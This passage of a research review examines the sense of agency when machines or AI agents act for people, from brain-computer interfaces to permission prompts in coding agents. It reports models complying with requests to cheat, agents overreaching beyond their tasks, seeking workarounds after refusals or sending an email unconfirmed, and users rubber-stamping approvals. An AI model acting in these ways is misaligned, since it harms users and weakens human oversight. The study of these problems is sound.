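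The wording of the questions may matter too. Berberian and colleagues asked people whether they had caused the manoeuvre, while Ueda and colleagues asked whether the cursor was under their control. Someone who steers a computer-assisted cursor to the right place could reasonably report a lot of control but take only part of the credit for the result.

### Control of the goal and control of the movement

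If success can make up for lost control over a movement, control of the goal may matter more than control of the details. Kumar and Srinivasan tested this in *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach* (2014), using a contest where several agents pursued the same goal and each participant partly controlled one of them. Afterwards, participants said which agent they thought was theirs, how sure they were and how much they had controlled it. According to Limerick and colleagues, when people controlled the goal, how much they controlled the movement did not affect their sense of agency.

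Limerick and colleagues describe another experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan, in which people aimed at targets with a joystick that gave them low, medium or full control. They pulled a trigger, saw a blue circle appear and estimated the delay between the two. Binding weakened as the computer took over more of the movement, but only when people missed the target.

The second experiment has a selection problem, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to hit or miss. Someone with little control will hit the target mainly when the computer moves the cursor where she wanted. On those trials, the movement may also have matched her expectations better than when she missed. Either reaching the target or a movement that felt less strange might therefore have protected binding.

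This finding is also in tension with the pointing experiment, where people's binding weakened even when the software did what they intended. Control of the goal probably matters, but it doesn't always make up for losing control of the movement.

### Help with steering

In a car, as with the joystick, the person and the software often steer at the same time, but Wen and colleagues describe a driving-simulator study with a different result. Drivers reported significantly less agency with the software than when they steered without help, even though it corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road.

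Wen and colleagues suggest that drivers easily noticed these corrections. Ueda's cursor received steady help, whereas the car mostly moved as the driver commanded and then suddenly did something she hadn't commanded. The corrections also came when she was already making a mistake, so they may have drawn attention to it. If so, a small amount of abrupt help could reduce the sense of agency more than a large amount of smooth help. The study didn't test this, because it compared only assisted, automated and manual driving.

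Another reviewed study found that drivers took longer to brake in an emergency when they used cruise control, especially if they were older. The delay may partly reflect the wider problem that people monitor automated systems poorly, but it isn't direct evidence about the sense of agency. Drivers whose feet aren't already controlling the speed may simply need more time to prepare the movement.

The usual measures of the sense of agency are hard to apply on the road. Temporal binding requires a delay between an action and its result, which would be dangerous in a steering system, and repeatedly asking drivers about their feeling of control would interrupt the driving. Researchers can ask at the end of a trip, but the answer may not reflect a brief loss of that feeling halfway through.

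### Acting through a brain-computer interface

A brain-computer interface lets a person act without moving her muscles in the ordinary way. A decoder, usually software trained on recordings of her brain activity, estimates which movement she has in mind. The system then moves a cursor, a robotic hand or her own paralysed hand. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues note in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (2021) that users lack the normal sensations of moving, have less reliable control and tire more.

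The decoder can be wrong. If a person tries to open her hand and it closes, her brain activity helped cause the movement, but she didn't intend it. Researchers can imitate such errors by decoding a command correctly and then displaying the opposite movement.

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) had healthy people move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. A decoder inferred the direction from electrodes on their scalps, and after each trial they said whether they felt they had controlled the cursor. In the first experiment, which had eight participants, people felt in control on 84 per cent of trials when the cursor followed the decoder without added delay, and on 58 per cent when the delay was 3.75 seconds. When the cursor moved in the opposite direction to the decoded one, they felt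 in control on only 20 to 34 per cent of trials, depending on the delay.

The decoder identified the intended direction about equally well in all these conditions, but the movement people saw differed. In a second experiment with seven other people, delays of up to a second made no detectable difference, although much shorter delays can weaken the sense of agency over ordinary movements.

On some trials in both experiments, the cursor moved at random, yet participants still felt in control on 39 per cent of these trials on average, with large differences between people. They were about as likely to say they were in control as not when the cursor happened to move in the right direction 65 per cent of the time. An error can therefore strengthen the sense of agency if it produces the movement the person wanted. For example, if someone tries to move the cursor left, but the decoder reads this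 as right and the display then reverses the command, the cursor goes left and she may feel that she moved it.

Designers could exploit this by making an interface seem better than it is. *Mine Works Better* reports that people rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7 when a robotic avatar responded correctly on 80 per cent of attempts. When false successes raised the apparent success rate to 90 per cent, the rating rose to 4.6. Such feedback has helped some people with poor control to improve, but it made people who already had good control worse at controlling the interface.

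### An interface that moves a paralysed hand

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) studied a paralysed man who had used an implanted interface for two years. Ninety-six electrodes recorded activity in the part of his brain that controls hand movements. The system could then stimulate muscles in his forearm to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb.

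The researchers told the participant which movement to make. After the decoder had identified it correctly, they gave him feedback of either that movement or the opposite one. In the first experiment, he saw a virtual arm move. In the second, the system moved his real hand, which he could feel but not see. The third combined both kinds of feedback. After each movement, he said whether he had felt in control.

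| Feedback | Felt in control, matching movement | Felt in control, opposite movement |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual arm | 93.8% | 5.2% |
| Real hand | 97.5% | 8.8% |
| Both together | 100% | 7.6% |

When what the participant felt conflicted with what he saw, he reported being in control on 68.9 per cent of trials if his real hand moved correctly and the virtual one didn't, compared with 52.2 per cent in the reverse case. He was also less confident in his answers on these trials than when both hands moved correctly. The feeling in his muscles seems to have mattered more than what he saw. Evans and colleagues found that vision dominated, but their participants' hands didn't move, so they had no such feeling to rely on.

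When the system moved his hand the wrong way, his sense of agency weakened, and activity in the recorded area began to resemble the activity for that movement instead of the one he had intended. The decoder became less accurate, and its evidence for the opposite movement increased. An uncorrected error could therefore make it harder for the system to recover his original intention. The virtual arm alone did not have this effect.

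The decoder was also more accurate on trials where he felt in control, at least when the feedback involved his real hand. But correct feedback could improve both accuracy and the feeling of control, so this doesn't show that feeling in control makes a decoder work better. To account for this, Serino and colleagues compared trials with the same conflicting feedback, and found a significant difference in only one of the two kinds of conflict. Even there, clearer brain signals might have caused the feeling of control rather than resulted from it.

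All these results come from one highly trained man. He may have learned to recognise each movement by how the stimulation felt on his skin, and his brain may have changed after his injury. The large difference between correct and wrong movements is convincing in his case, but other users may give more weight to what they see.

### What preserves the sense of agency

Keeping some choice seems to help people retain a sense of agency. In the aircraft task, agency fell on both measures as soon as the machine chose the heading, even though participants still set and engaged it themselves. In *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, Barlas and Kopp (2018) had people press one of four arrow keys, either on instruction or by choosing among two, three or four. The number of options affected both binding and ratings of control, independently of whether the arrow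 on the screen matched the key. The evidence that choice matters is reasonably good for simple actions, but neither experiment involved a decision with serious consequences.

The case for continuous involvement is weaker. Ueda's results support it, as does a study of a remotely operated construction machine that Wen and colleagues review. In that study, software that blended the operator's path with an ideal one improved performance and kept the sense of agency about as high as under manual control. When the software directed the machine towards the goal instead, the sense of agency fell sharply. But drivers felt less agency when software corrected their steering, so continuous movement doesn't preserve the sense of agency if the machine interrupts it.

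Of the influences on the sense of agency, predictable results have the strongest support. People feel less control when a cursor or hand moves the wrong way, whether they are using a joystick or a brain-computer interface. Predictability can also create a sense of agency without control. In one experiment that Wen and colleagues describe, two people used joysticks to keep a cursor on a moving target. A cooperative partner's predictable movements increased a participant's sense of agency, even when those movements were unrelated to the participant's own.

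Almost all of this evidence concerns movements and results that follow within seconds. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, screened 434 articles on human-computer interaction and found only 27 that examined agency when technology supports mental abilities such as memory or decision-making. The traveller's agent could reasonably let her choose among three hotels, but its designers can't work out from experiments with joysticks and autopilots how much more in control she would feel.

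## What people feel and claim when a machine acts on their instruction

A person who uses an AI agent gives an instruction and leaves the action to the agent. Psychologists have studied similar situations by having one person instruct another and, more recently, by having a person instruct a computer.

### Giving orders to people

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, had pairs of people press keys in turn. The leader pressed a key when she liked, and a tone followed 100 to 600 milliseconds later. The follower pressed a second key as soon as she heard the tone. In the second of two experiments, the follower's press also produced a tone. At the end of each trial, one person estimated how long one of these intervals had lasted.

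Leaders judged the interval between the first tone and the follower's press to be shorter than followers did. Pfister and colleagues take this as binding and conclude that leaders felt some agency over the follower's action. Leaders and followers gave similar estimates of the interval between the follower's press and the final tone, so there was no sign that leaders felt agency over the outcome of that action.

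That second finding is hard to interpret, because Pfister and colleagues measured a leader's binding by comparing her estimates with the follower's. The follower had pressed the key that produced the final tone, so she would normally show binding too. If the leader's estimates matched the follower's, both may have felt agency over the tone, or neither. Pfister and colleagues think neither did. They suggest the tone may have come too long after the leader's press, or too much may have happened in between. The samples were also small, with 28 people in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

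In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), participants could earn money by pressing a key that took money from another participant or gave that person a painful electric shock. In one of the experiments, people judged the delay between the press and a tone to be 367 milliseconds on average when they chose for themselves, and 426 when an experimenter told them what to do. They also said they felt less responsible under orders.

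The agency that a person loses by obeying might pass to whoever gives the order. To find out, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, put women in groups of three and had them take turns in three roles. One pressed the keys, one received the shocks, and one, the commander, either gave the orders or just watched. The first experiment, with 35 people, produced these averages:

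| Role | Estimated delay between key press and tone | Responsibility claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the key by choice | 437 ms | 89% |
| Pressed the key under orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Gave the orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Watched someone else choose | 475 ms | not reported |

Commanders said they were responsible, but the delay seemed as long to them as when they only watched. This could be because they spoke their orders and so made no hand movement. In a second experiment, commanders sent their orders by pressing a key, and their time estimates still didn't depend on whether the other person had to obey. But they were now judging the delay from their own key press to the tone. This delay included the other person's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable and could have hidden a small difference.

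In the second experiment, commanders rated their responsibility at 90 per cent when the other person had to obey, but at only 42 per cent when she could refuse. Their ratings depended on how far the order determined what happened. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may claim responsibility because they know they ought to feel it, but the difference between the two ratings shows that this can't be the whole explanation.

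### Giving orders to machines

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, compared giving orders to a person with giving orders to a robot that pressed whichever button the commander had selected. The 48 participants rated their responsibility at 86 per cent with the robot and 76 per cent with the person. Their time estimates did not differ between the two conditions, and they ordered about the same number of shocks in each. Participants may have taken more responsibility with the robot because it could not refuse an order and so could not share the blame.

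Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, adapted Pfister's task by replacing the follower with a computer. In the first of their two online studies, with 35 people analysed, a key press produced a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In one condition, people chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

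People estimated one of the three intervals on each trial. After adjustment for the intervals' actual lengths, the estimates were too short for the interval before the beep, about right for the one before the voice, and too long for the one before the square moved. Choosing the direction made no difference.

Didion and colleagues had doubts about this design because the beep came between the person's action and the computer's response, and because participants had no reason to care where the square went. In the second study, with data from 47 people, they removed the beep and replaced the square with a ghost that won or lost ten points depending on whether it moved left or right. People who could choose the direction chose the winning one on 99 per cent of trials.

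People judged the interval between their key press and the voice to be 41.9 milliseconds shorter than expected for its length, a significant difference. They judged the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement to be 30.6 milliseconds longer than expected, which just missed significance (p = .059). Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the ghost's movement.

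After every 18 trials, participants also rated how much they had caused the ghost to move, from 0 to 4. They mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction and that they hadn't when the computer had chosen it, whether they won or lost points. If Didion and colleagues are right about what people felt, participants claimed to have caused a movement they didn't feel they had caused.

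### Was the feeling really missing?

To show that binding is absent, researchers need to know how long the same interval seems when the person does nothing. Didion and colleagues had no such condition, so they compared the estimates with zero.

People tend to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones, so the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of length and analysed the remaining errors. These errors average about zero across all the trials, whatever people felt, so a score of zero represents the average error rather than an absence of binding. Suppose people felt agency over both events, and this shortened their estimates of the first interval by 100 milliseconds and the second by 30. The average error would be −65. Measured from that average, the first interval would score −35 and the second +35, and the second would appear to show no binding. The real scores,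 −41.9 and +30.6, also lie on either side of zero at roughly equal distances.

Didion and colleagues report that the unadjusted errors in their first study followed a similar pattern. But people also misjudge intervals they only watch, as they did in Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments, so an unadjusted error of zero doesn't indicate an absence of agency either.

The two intervals also began with different events. The first began when the participant moved a finger, which may be enough to make an interval seem shorter even without any intention, as Kong, Aberkane and colleagues found. The second began with a spoken word, and participants may have differed on whether to count from the start or end of the word. Timing also depended on each participant's computer and headphones, and online binding results can depend on the method.

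The study therefore shows that the first interval seemed shorter than the second, but not whether agency was part of the reason. A better test would compare estimates of the second interval from people who gave the instruction with estimates from people who pressed nothing and only watched the computer speak and the ghost move.

One comparison in the study avoids most of these problems. People saw and heard the same kinds of events at the same delays whether they chose the direction or left it to the computer. Who chose the direction greatly changed people's ratings of their part in causing the movement, but it had no detectable effect on their time estimates. With 47 people, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, this is good evidence that something affected the ratings without affecting the time estimates.

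### A partner who might act first

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), participants watched a circle grow on a screen and lost more points the longer they let it grow. They could stop it by pressing the space bar, which also produced a tone, and the circle changed colour up to a second or so later. They sometimes worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a virtual partner with a smiling face that could also stop the circle. In a passive condition, they watched the circle stop by itself.

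Bobby was a program set to respond on 30 per cent of trials. For both conditions in which people could act, the researchers analysed only trials on which the participant had stopped the circle.

In the first experiment, 123 people rated their control over the outcome at 69 out of 100 when they worked alone and 63 when they worked with Bobby. They also held down a key to reproduce the delay between the tone and the colour change. Their reproductions averaged 110 per cent of the real delay when they only watched, 98 per cent when they worked alone and 91 per cent when they worked with Bobby. So people reported less control with Bobby but showed more binding, meaning they reproduced the delay as shorter. In a second experiment, 102 people showed the same pattern, with control ratings of 72 alone and 62 with Bobby, and reproductions of 89 and 84 per cent.

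The drop in ratings is well supported, but the increase in binding is not. With both experiments combined, the binding data were only about three times as likely if Bobby made a difference as if he made none. The second experiment also included a condition in which Bobby watched but couldn't act. Ratings in that condition were about as high as when people worked alone, so his ability to act lowered them. Binding did not differ significantly between trials in which Bobby could only watch and those in which he could act.

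In an earlier study, Obhi and Hall had two people press a space bar together. Both showed binding for the tone that followed, though only the person who started the press claimed to have caused it. According to Didion and colleagues, Obhi and Hall did not find the same binding when a computer replaced the second person. Given this contrary result, it is too early to say that artificial partners generally strengthen binding.

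### Why ratings and time estimates come apart

Le and colleagues argue that the two measures reflect different processes. People who work with Bobby have to think about what he might do, which makes it harder to decide whether to act and leaves them feeling less responsible. But they can also leave the job to him, so pressing the key is more of a choice than when they are alone, and having a choice can strengthen binding.

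The lower ratings may simply have been accurate. When someone works alone, the circle turns red unless she stops it. When Bobby might also stop it, her key press makes less difference on average, so she has less actual control. Commanders whose orders the other person could refuse and people whose computer chose the ghost's direction also had less control, and they too gave lower ratings.

On the causal account of binding, time estimates depend instead on how strongly a person connects two events. Bobby's presence might have strengthened that connection, because he produced a different tone when he acted. A participant who heard her own tone therefore learned that she, not Bobby, had stopped the circle.

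This explanation would not require a hidden feeling of agency that contradicts what people say. It also suggests that the traveller's answer will depend on what she decided. She will probably say she booked the hotel if she chose it from three the agent showed her, but if the agent chose, she may give it some of the credit or blame.

Two findings suggest that people keep more responsibility when a machine seems unable to decide anything. Le and colleagues describe experiments by Ciardo and colleagues in which people felt less in control when a robot could also act, but not when a mechanical pump could. Commanders also gave higher ratings when a simple device carried out their orders. An AI agent that compares hotels and explains its choice seems much more able to decide, but none of these experiments used one. Didion's computer followed a script, Bobby was a short program, and Caspar's robot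 pressed buttons.

### Who wrote the text?

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, with 30 and 96 people, on whether participants considered themselves the owners and authors when a language model wrote short personal texts for them. The model wrote text but did not carry out tasks with tools.

Participants mostly did not feel they owned the generated text, but they also tended not to name the AI as its author when they published it. Adapting the model to a participant's own style did not change this. However, participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

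People can thus feel less ownership than they claim in public. This need not be dishonest, since participants may have seen the model as a tool like a spellchecker, which few writers credit. But that can't fully explain the result, because people also failed to credit ghostwriters they believed to be human, even though they were more willing to attribute ownership to them than to the model.

A person can therefore answer "Is this text yours?" and "Whose name should go on it?" differently within minutes. If her agent writes a thank-you note to the conference organisers, the traveller may sign it without hesitation and still feel that she didn't write it.

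### Getting a result without asking for it

If people feel less responsible for what others do on their orders, they might order things they wouldn't do themselves. The shock experiments gave mixed results on this. In Caspar and colleagues' first experiment in 2018, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave when they pressed the key by choice, 31.6 out of 60 compared with 29.2. In the second, they ordered fewer, 31.3 compared with 36.3.

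In the 2022 study, people who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks. That correlation doesn't show which came first. Feeling responsible may lead people to hold back, but people who have ordered many shocks may also prefer to think they weren't responsible.

These commanders had to say each time whether they wanted a shock. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what happens when people can give vaguer instructions. Participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine through one of several interfaces.

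About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give the machine explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a three, about 75 per cent were honest. When they only set a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, honesty fell to between 12 and 16 per cent. People also cheated more when they chose the data the machine would learn from than when they gave it explicit rules.

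A person who wants to cheat has to write down the lie if she gives the machine explicit rules. If she sets a goal instead, she can ask for profit and get the same money when the machine misreports the die, without having asked for a lie. Some participants may not have thought through what asking for profit would lead to, but misreporting was the only way to increase it, since the payment depended only on the reported number.

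The programs behind these interfaces were simple, not AI agents. In later experiments, Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language for either language models or other people. Participants did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from people. But the models were far more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. A human assistant can refuse to cheat, and a person who delegates to a machine that complies loses that check, although newer models may behave differently.

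People naturally give vague instructions when they use ordinary language. Suppose the traveller returns from Lisbon and tells her agent to "get as much of this trip reimbursed as possible". If the agent lists a dinner with friends as a business meal, she has gained from a false claim she never asked for and may not know about. Whether she would be legally responsible is a separate question.

Didion and colleagues recommend adding some friction where designers want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions. They did not test this, but the results with explicit rules give some reason to expect it to help. For example, the agent could ask the traveller, "Was the dinner on 12 May a business meal?" before submitting her claim, so that she would have to tell any lie herself.

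## Believing one is in control and being in control

A person can believe she controls something she cannot affect, or be formally in charge of a machine she has little chance of correcting. Psychologists and engineers studied both problems decades before people began approving the actions of AI agents.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer describes a lottery among office workers in which tickets cost a dollar. Some people chose their own ticket, while others took the one the seller gave them. Before the draw, the seller asked how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96.

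Every ticket was equally likely to win, so these people had a choice but no control, like those who picked between identical envelopes in the experiment by Langlois and colleagues. Langer argued that choosing makes people more confident even when the outcome is pure chance, because choosing is normally part of games of skill.

The prices are only indirect evidence that people think a ticket they picked is more likely to win. Someone might ask more for a ticket because she has grown fond of it, or because she worries about how she would feel if she sold it and it won.

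Later studies had mixed results. Anton Kühberger and colleagues reported in 1995 that they had difficulty reproducing the price difference. Presson and Benassi pooled dozens of experiments on the illusion of control in 1996 and found an effect, but few of those experiments asked people directly how much control they thought they had. In *Click'n'Roll* (2016), Filippin and Crosetto used real money and let some people choose their gamble or settle its outcome themselves. Neither kind of control changed how people bet or how likely they thought they were to win. People probably overestimate their control in some situations, but the large price difference Langer found is a poor guide to how often or by how much.

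### Settings that do nothing

A lottery is obviously a matter of chance, but it is much harder to tell whether a setting on a website works. In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a social media feed with controls for what it showed. Some of the controls worked and others had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't show what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

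People can believe that a feed setting works when it does nothing, because nobody knows exactly what the feed would have shown with a different setting. A booking agent could have the same problem. If it offered the traveller a slider for "quiet street" and she liked the hotel it found, she would have no reason to suspect that the slider did nothing. To find out, she would have to run the same search with the slider at each end and compare the hotels.

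### Being allowed to adjust an algorithm

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied controls that have a real but small effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked people to forecast how well students would do in a mathematics test, and paid them for accuracy. People could use a statistical model's forecasts or make their own. In one experiment, 47 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, 70 per cent chose it. When the limit was 2 points, 68 per cent did.

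Participants knew the model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 points on average. Someone who moved every forecast 2 points in the right direction would still be wrong by about 15.5 points, so the adjustment gave people very little actual control over their accuracy. Being able to adjust the forecasts mattered because it persuaded people to use a model that generally forecast better than they did.

Whether such control is worth having therefore depends mostly on how good the algorithm is. If the model had been worse than people's own judgement, the same 2 points would have led them to use a worse tool, with too little room to correct it. A small adjustment is more valuable when the user knows something the algorithm doesn't. If the traveller can reduce the maximum walking distance because of her bad knee, that one setting is enough to get her a much better hotel.

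### In charge but out of the loop

Being able to stop a machine is of little use to someone who doesn't notice when it needs to be stopped. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to put people in this position. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

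People are poorly suited to both monitoring a machine and taking over from it. It is hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. To take over, the operator needs skills she no longer practises and time to work out what the machine has been doing, and she has to do this when something unusual has gone wrong. A more reliable machine makes this worse in one respect, because it gives her even less practice. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

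In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor an automated system. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while the system dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught only about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the system caught nearly all of them. So people could monitor the system, but they neglected to do so when they were busy and it seemed dependable.

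Taking over can be slow as well, as with the drivers who braked later in an emergency when they had been using cruise control.

### What users of a coding agent do

People who use AI agents are often doing other work at the same time. The best records of how people supervise agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses logs from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code at the time asked for permission before each action, but users could let it run without asking.

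Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for those with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: people stop approving each action and instead watch for problems and step in. That is plausible, but the logs aren't enough to establish it. People who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike the agent presumably stop using it long before their 750th session. We also can't tell from the logs how often users should have interrupted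 but didn't.

Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5 per cent were to change the requirements. People seem to step in much more often because the agent has misunderstood or lacks information than because they have changed their minds.

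The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such pauses can therefore return some control to a user who isn't watching, but the data don't show whether the agent paused at the right moments.

### Clicking through

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that, by default, Claude Code would stop asking permission for each action and a classifier would check actions automatically instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with data on how people used the prompts. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

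People could have read the requests and still approved nearly all of them, because most were probably harmless. To test whether people pay attention, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including all but 6 of those the testers refused.

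Early in a session, testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they caught about 5 per cent. This fits Bainbridge's argument, though testers who got through that many requests may have been hastier to begin with. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. But the detection rate is so low that more careful reading would have to raise it enormously before anyone could rely on such prompts.

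A tool can protect users better from harm without giving them more control. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A similar check on the traveller's agent might stop it from sending her passport details to a stranger, but choosing a hotel 2.8 kilometres from the venue wouldn't meet any of those criteria.

Refusing an agent's request may not give the user much control. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to reach the same goal after a refusal. This is helpful if the user objected to the method, but if she objected to the goal itself, she may have to refuse several attempts at it.

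### Feeling in control of an agent that does too much

Programmers may be unusual, so Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks they had given it. The other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

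One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent of the actions that went too far. The group with the automated review blocked 54 per cent, and the group with only rules blocked 40 per cent. Yet all three groups said they had a lot of control, with no reliable difference between them.

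The rules had little effect because people mostly used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. They saw fewer requests than people who decided on every action, about 11 compared with 18, so reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more selective.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nobody had asked the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, but almost everyone agreed when it offered. A person can form a new intention when she sees a good suggestion. It is harder to explain why people with rules approved more of the same actions than people without them. Those with rules might have relaxed because they had already set some limits. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may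 have differed from the start.

### What people say they want from agents

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 adults in the United States to imagine agents doing various tasks. Each person considered nine of the survey's 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than matters of mental health, physical health or professional work. They were less willing to delegate a task when they thought handing it over would make life less fulfilling. When answering in their own words, they often said an agent could do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say.

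The choice of "ask" in Yan's study fits this preference. But her participants wanted the final say and then mostly used it to agree. A survey can't reveal this gap, because people can imagine checking an agent's work without spending the time or effort to do it.

People can also react differently once an agent has acted. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing it to the students first. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting. The average rating was 4.65 out of 5 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for each of the other four tasks.

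Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for regretting that the agent acted without permission, even though it did the job well. All 20 students mentioned that the email had gone out without confirmation. One acknowledged having told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review it. These views are consistent because the student had a distal intention to send the professor an email, but had never decided to send this particular text.

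There is weaker evidence that the students regretted only the lack of permission. They also rated the email the least successful of the five results, at 3.70 out of 5 compared with 4.30 or more for the others, so some of their discomfort may have come from the email's content. The email task also differed from the others in being irreversible and in involving another person, so the study cannot separate the effects of these two factors.

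### Feeling more capable

People who use AI every day often describe a much broader gain in control. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits in 2025. Many felt more able to shape their lives. One woman credited AI with helping her communicate better at work and earn more. Another kept using her chatbot after it failed, ten hours before a meeting with investors, to produce the promised presentation.

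Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean the ability to take meaningful action in the world, so their participants were describing something closer to perceived control than to the sense of agency over a particular act. The researchers warn that feeling more capable may not lead to real or lasting gains. Their study can't settle this because it recruited only people who already used chatbots every day and had no comparison group, so the woman with the higher pay might have earned it anyway.

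People with unpredictable lives and little support perceived the largest gains in control. They may have benefited most, since they had the fewest alternatives, but they also had the most to lose by relying on the feeling of control if it was misleading.

### When an approval expresses an intention

An approval expresses an intention to do a particular thing when the person understands what she is approving and would have refused something she didn't want. The research company tested the second condition with the dangerous command. Most of the testers who approved it were presumably pressing the button to get on with the work, without intending to run that particular command.

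*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who keep approving requests so the agent can continue working, and stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. The requests themselves were also part of the problem. In 31 cases, the request didn't explain what approving it would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

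Habitual approval can still follow from a more general intention. Someone who deliberately turns on automatic approval has decided to let the agent work without her review, and may have good reasons. Someone who clicks "Approve" two hundred times without reading ends up with much the same arrangement, but she never decided on it, and the record makes it look as if she made two hundred separate decisions.

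The difference between believed and actual control matters if an agent learns from its user's approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect tiredness and pressure to finish rather than what the person prefers. An agent that treated such approval as a preference would ask less and less about things its user had never considered.

Rejections are usually better evidence of what someone intends than approvals are, since refusing interrupts the work. People rejected 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they did read them. A plan describes what the agent is going to do in terms people can compare with what they want.

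### Showing the consequence before the act

A permission request can describe an action accurately and still leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks for permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw data.

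Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of approval request. The first briefly described the action. The second added exactly what would be sent and to whom. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated the consequence in a sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked the sentence to the events that supported it.

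Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version, each judged six acceptable and six unacceptable requests:

| What the request showed | Unacceptable requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
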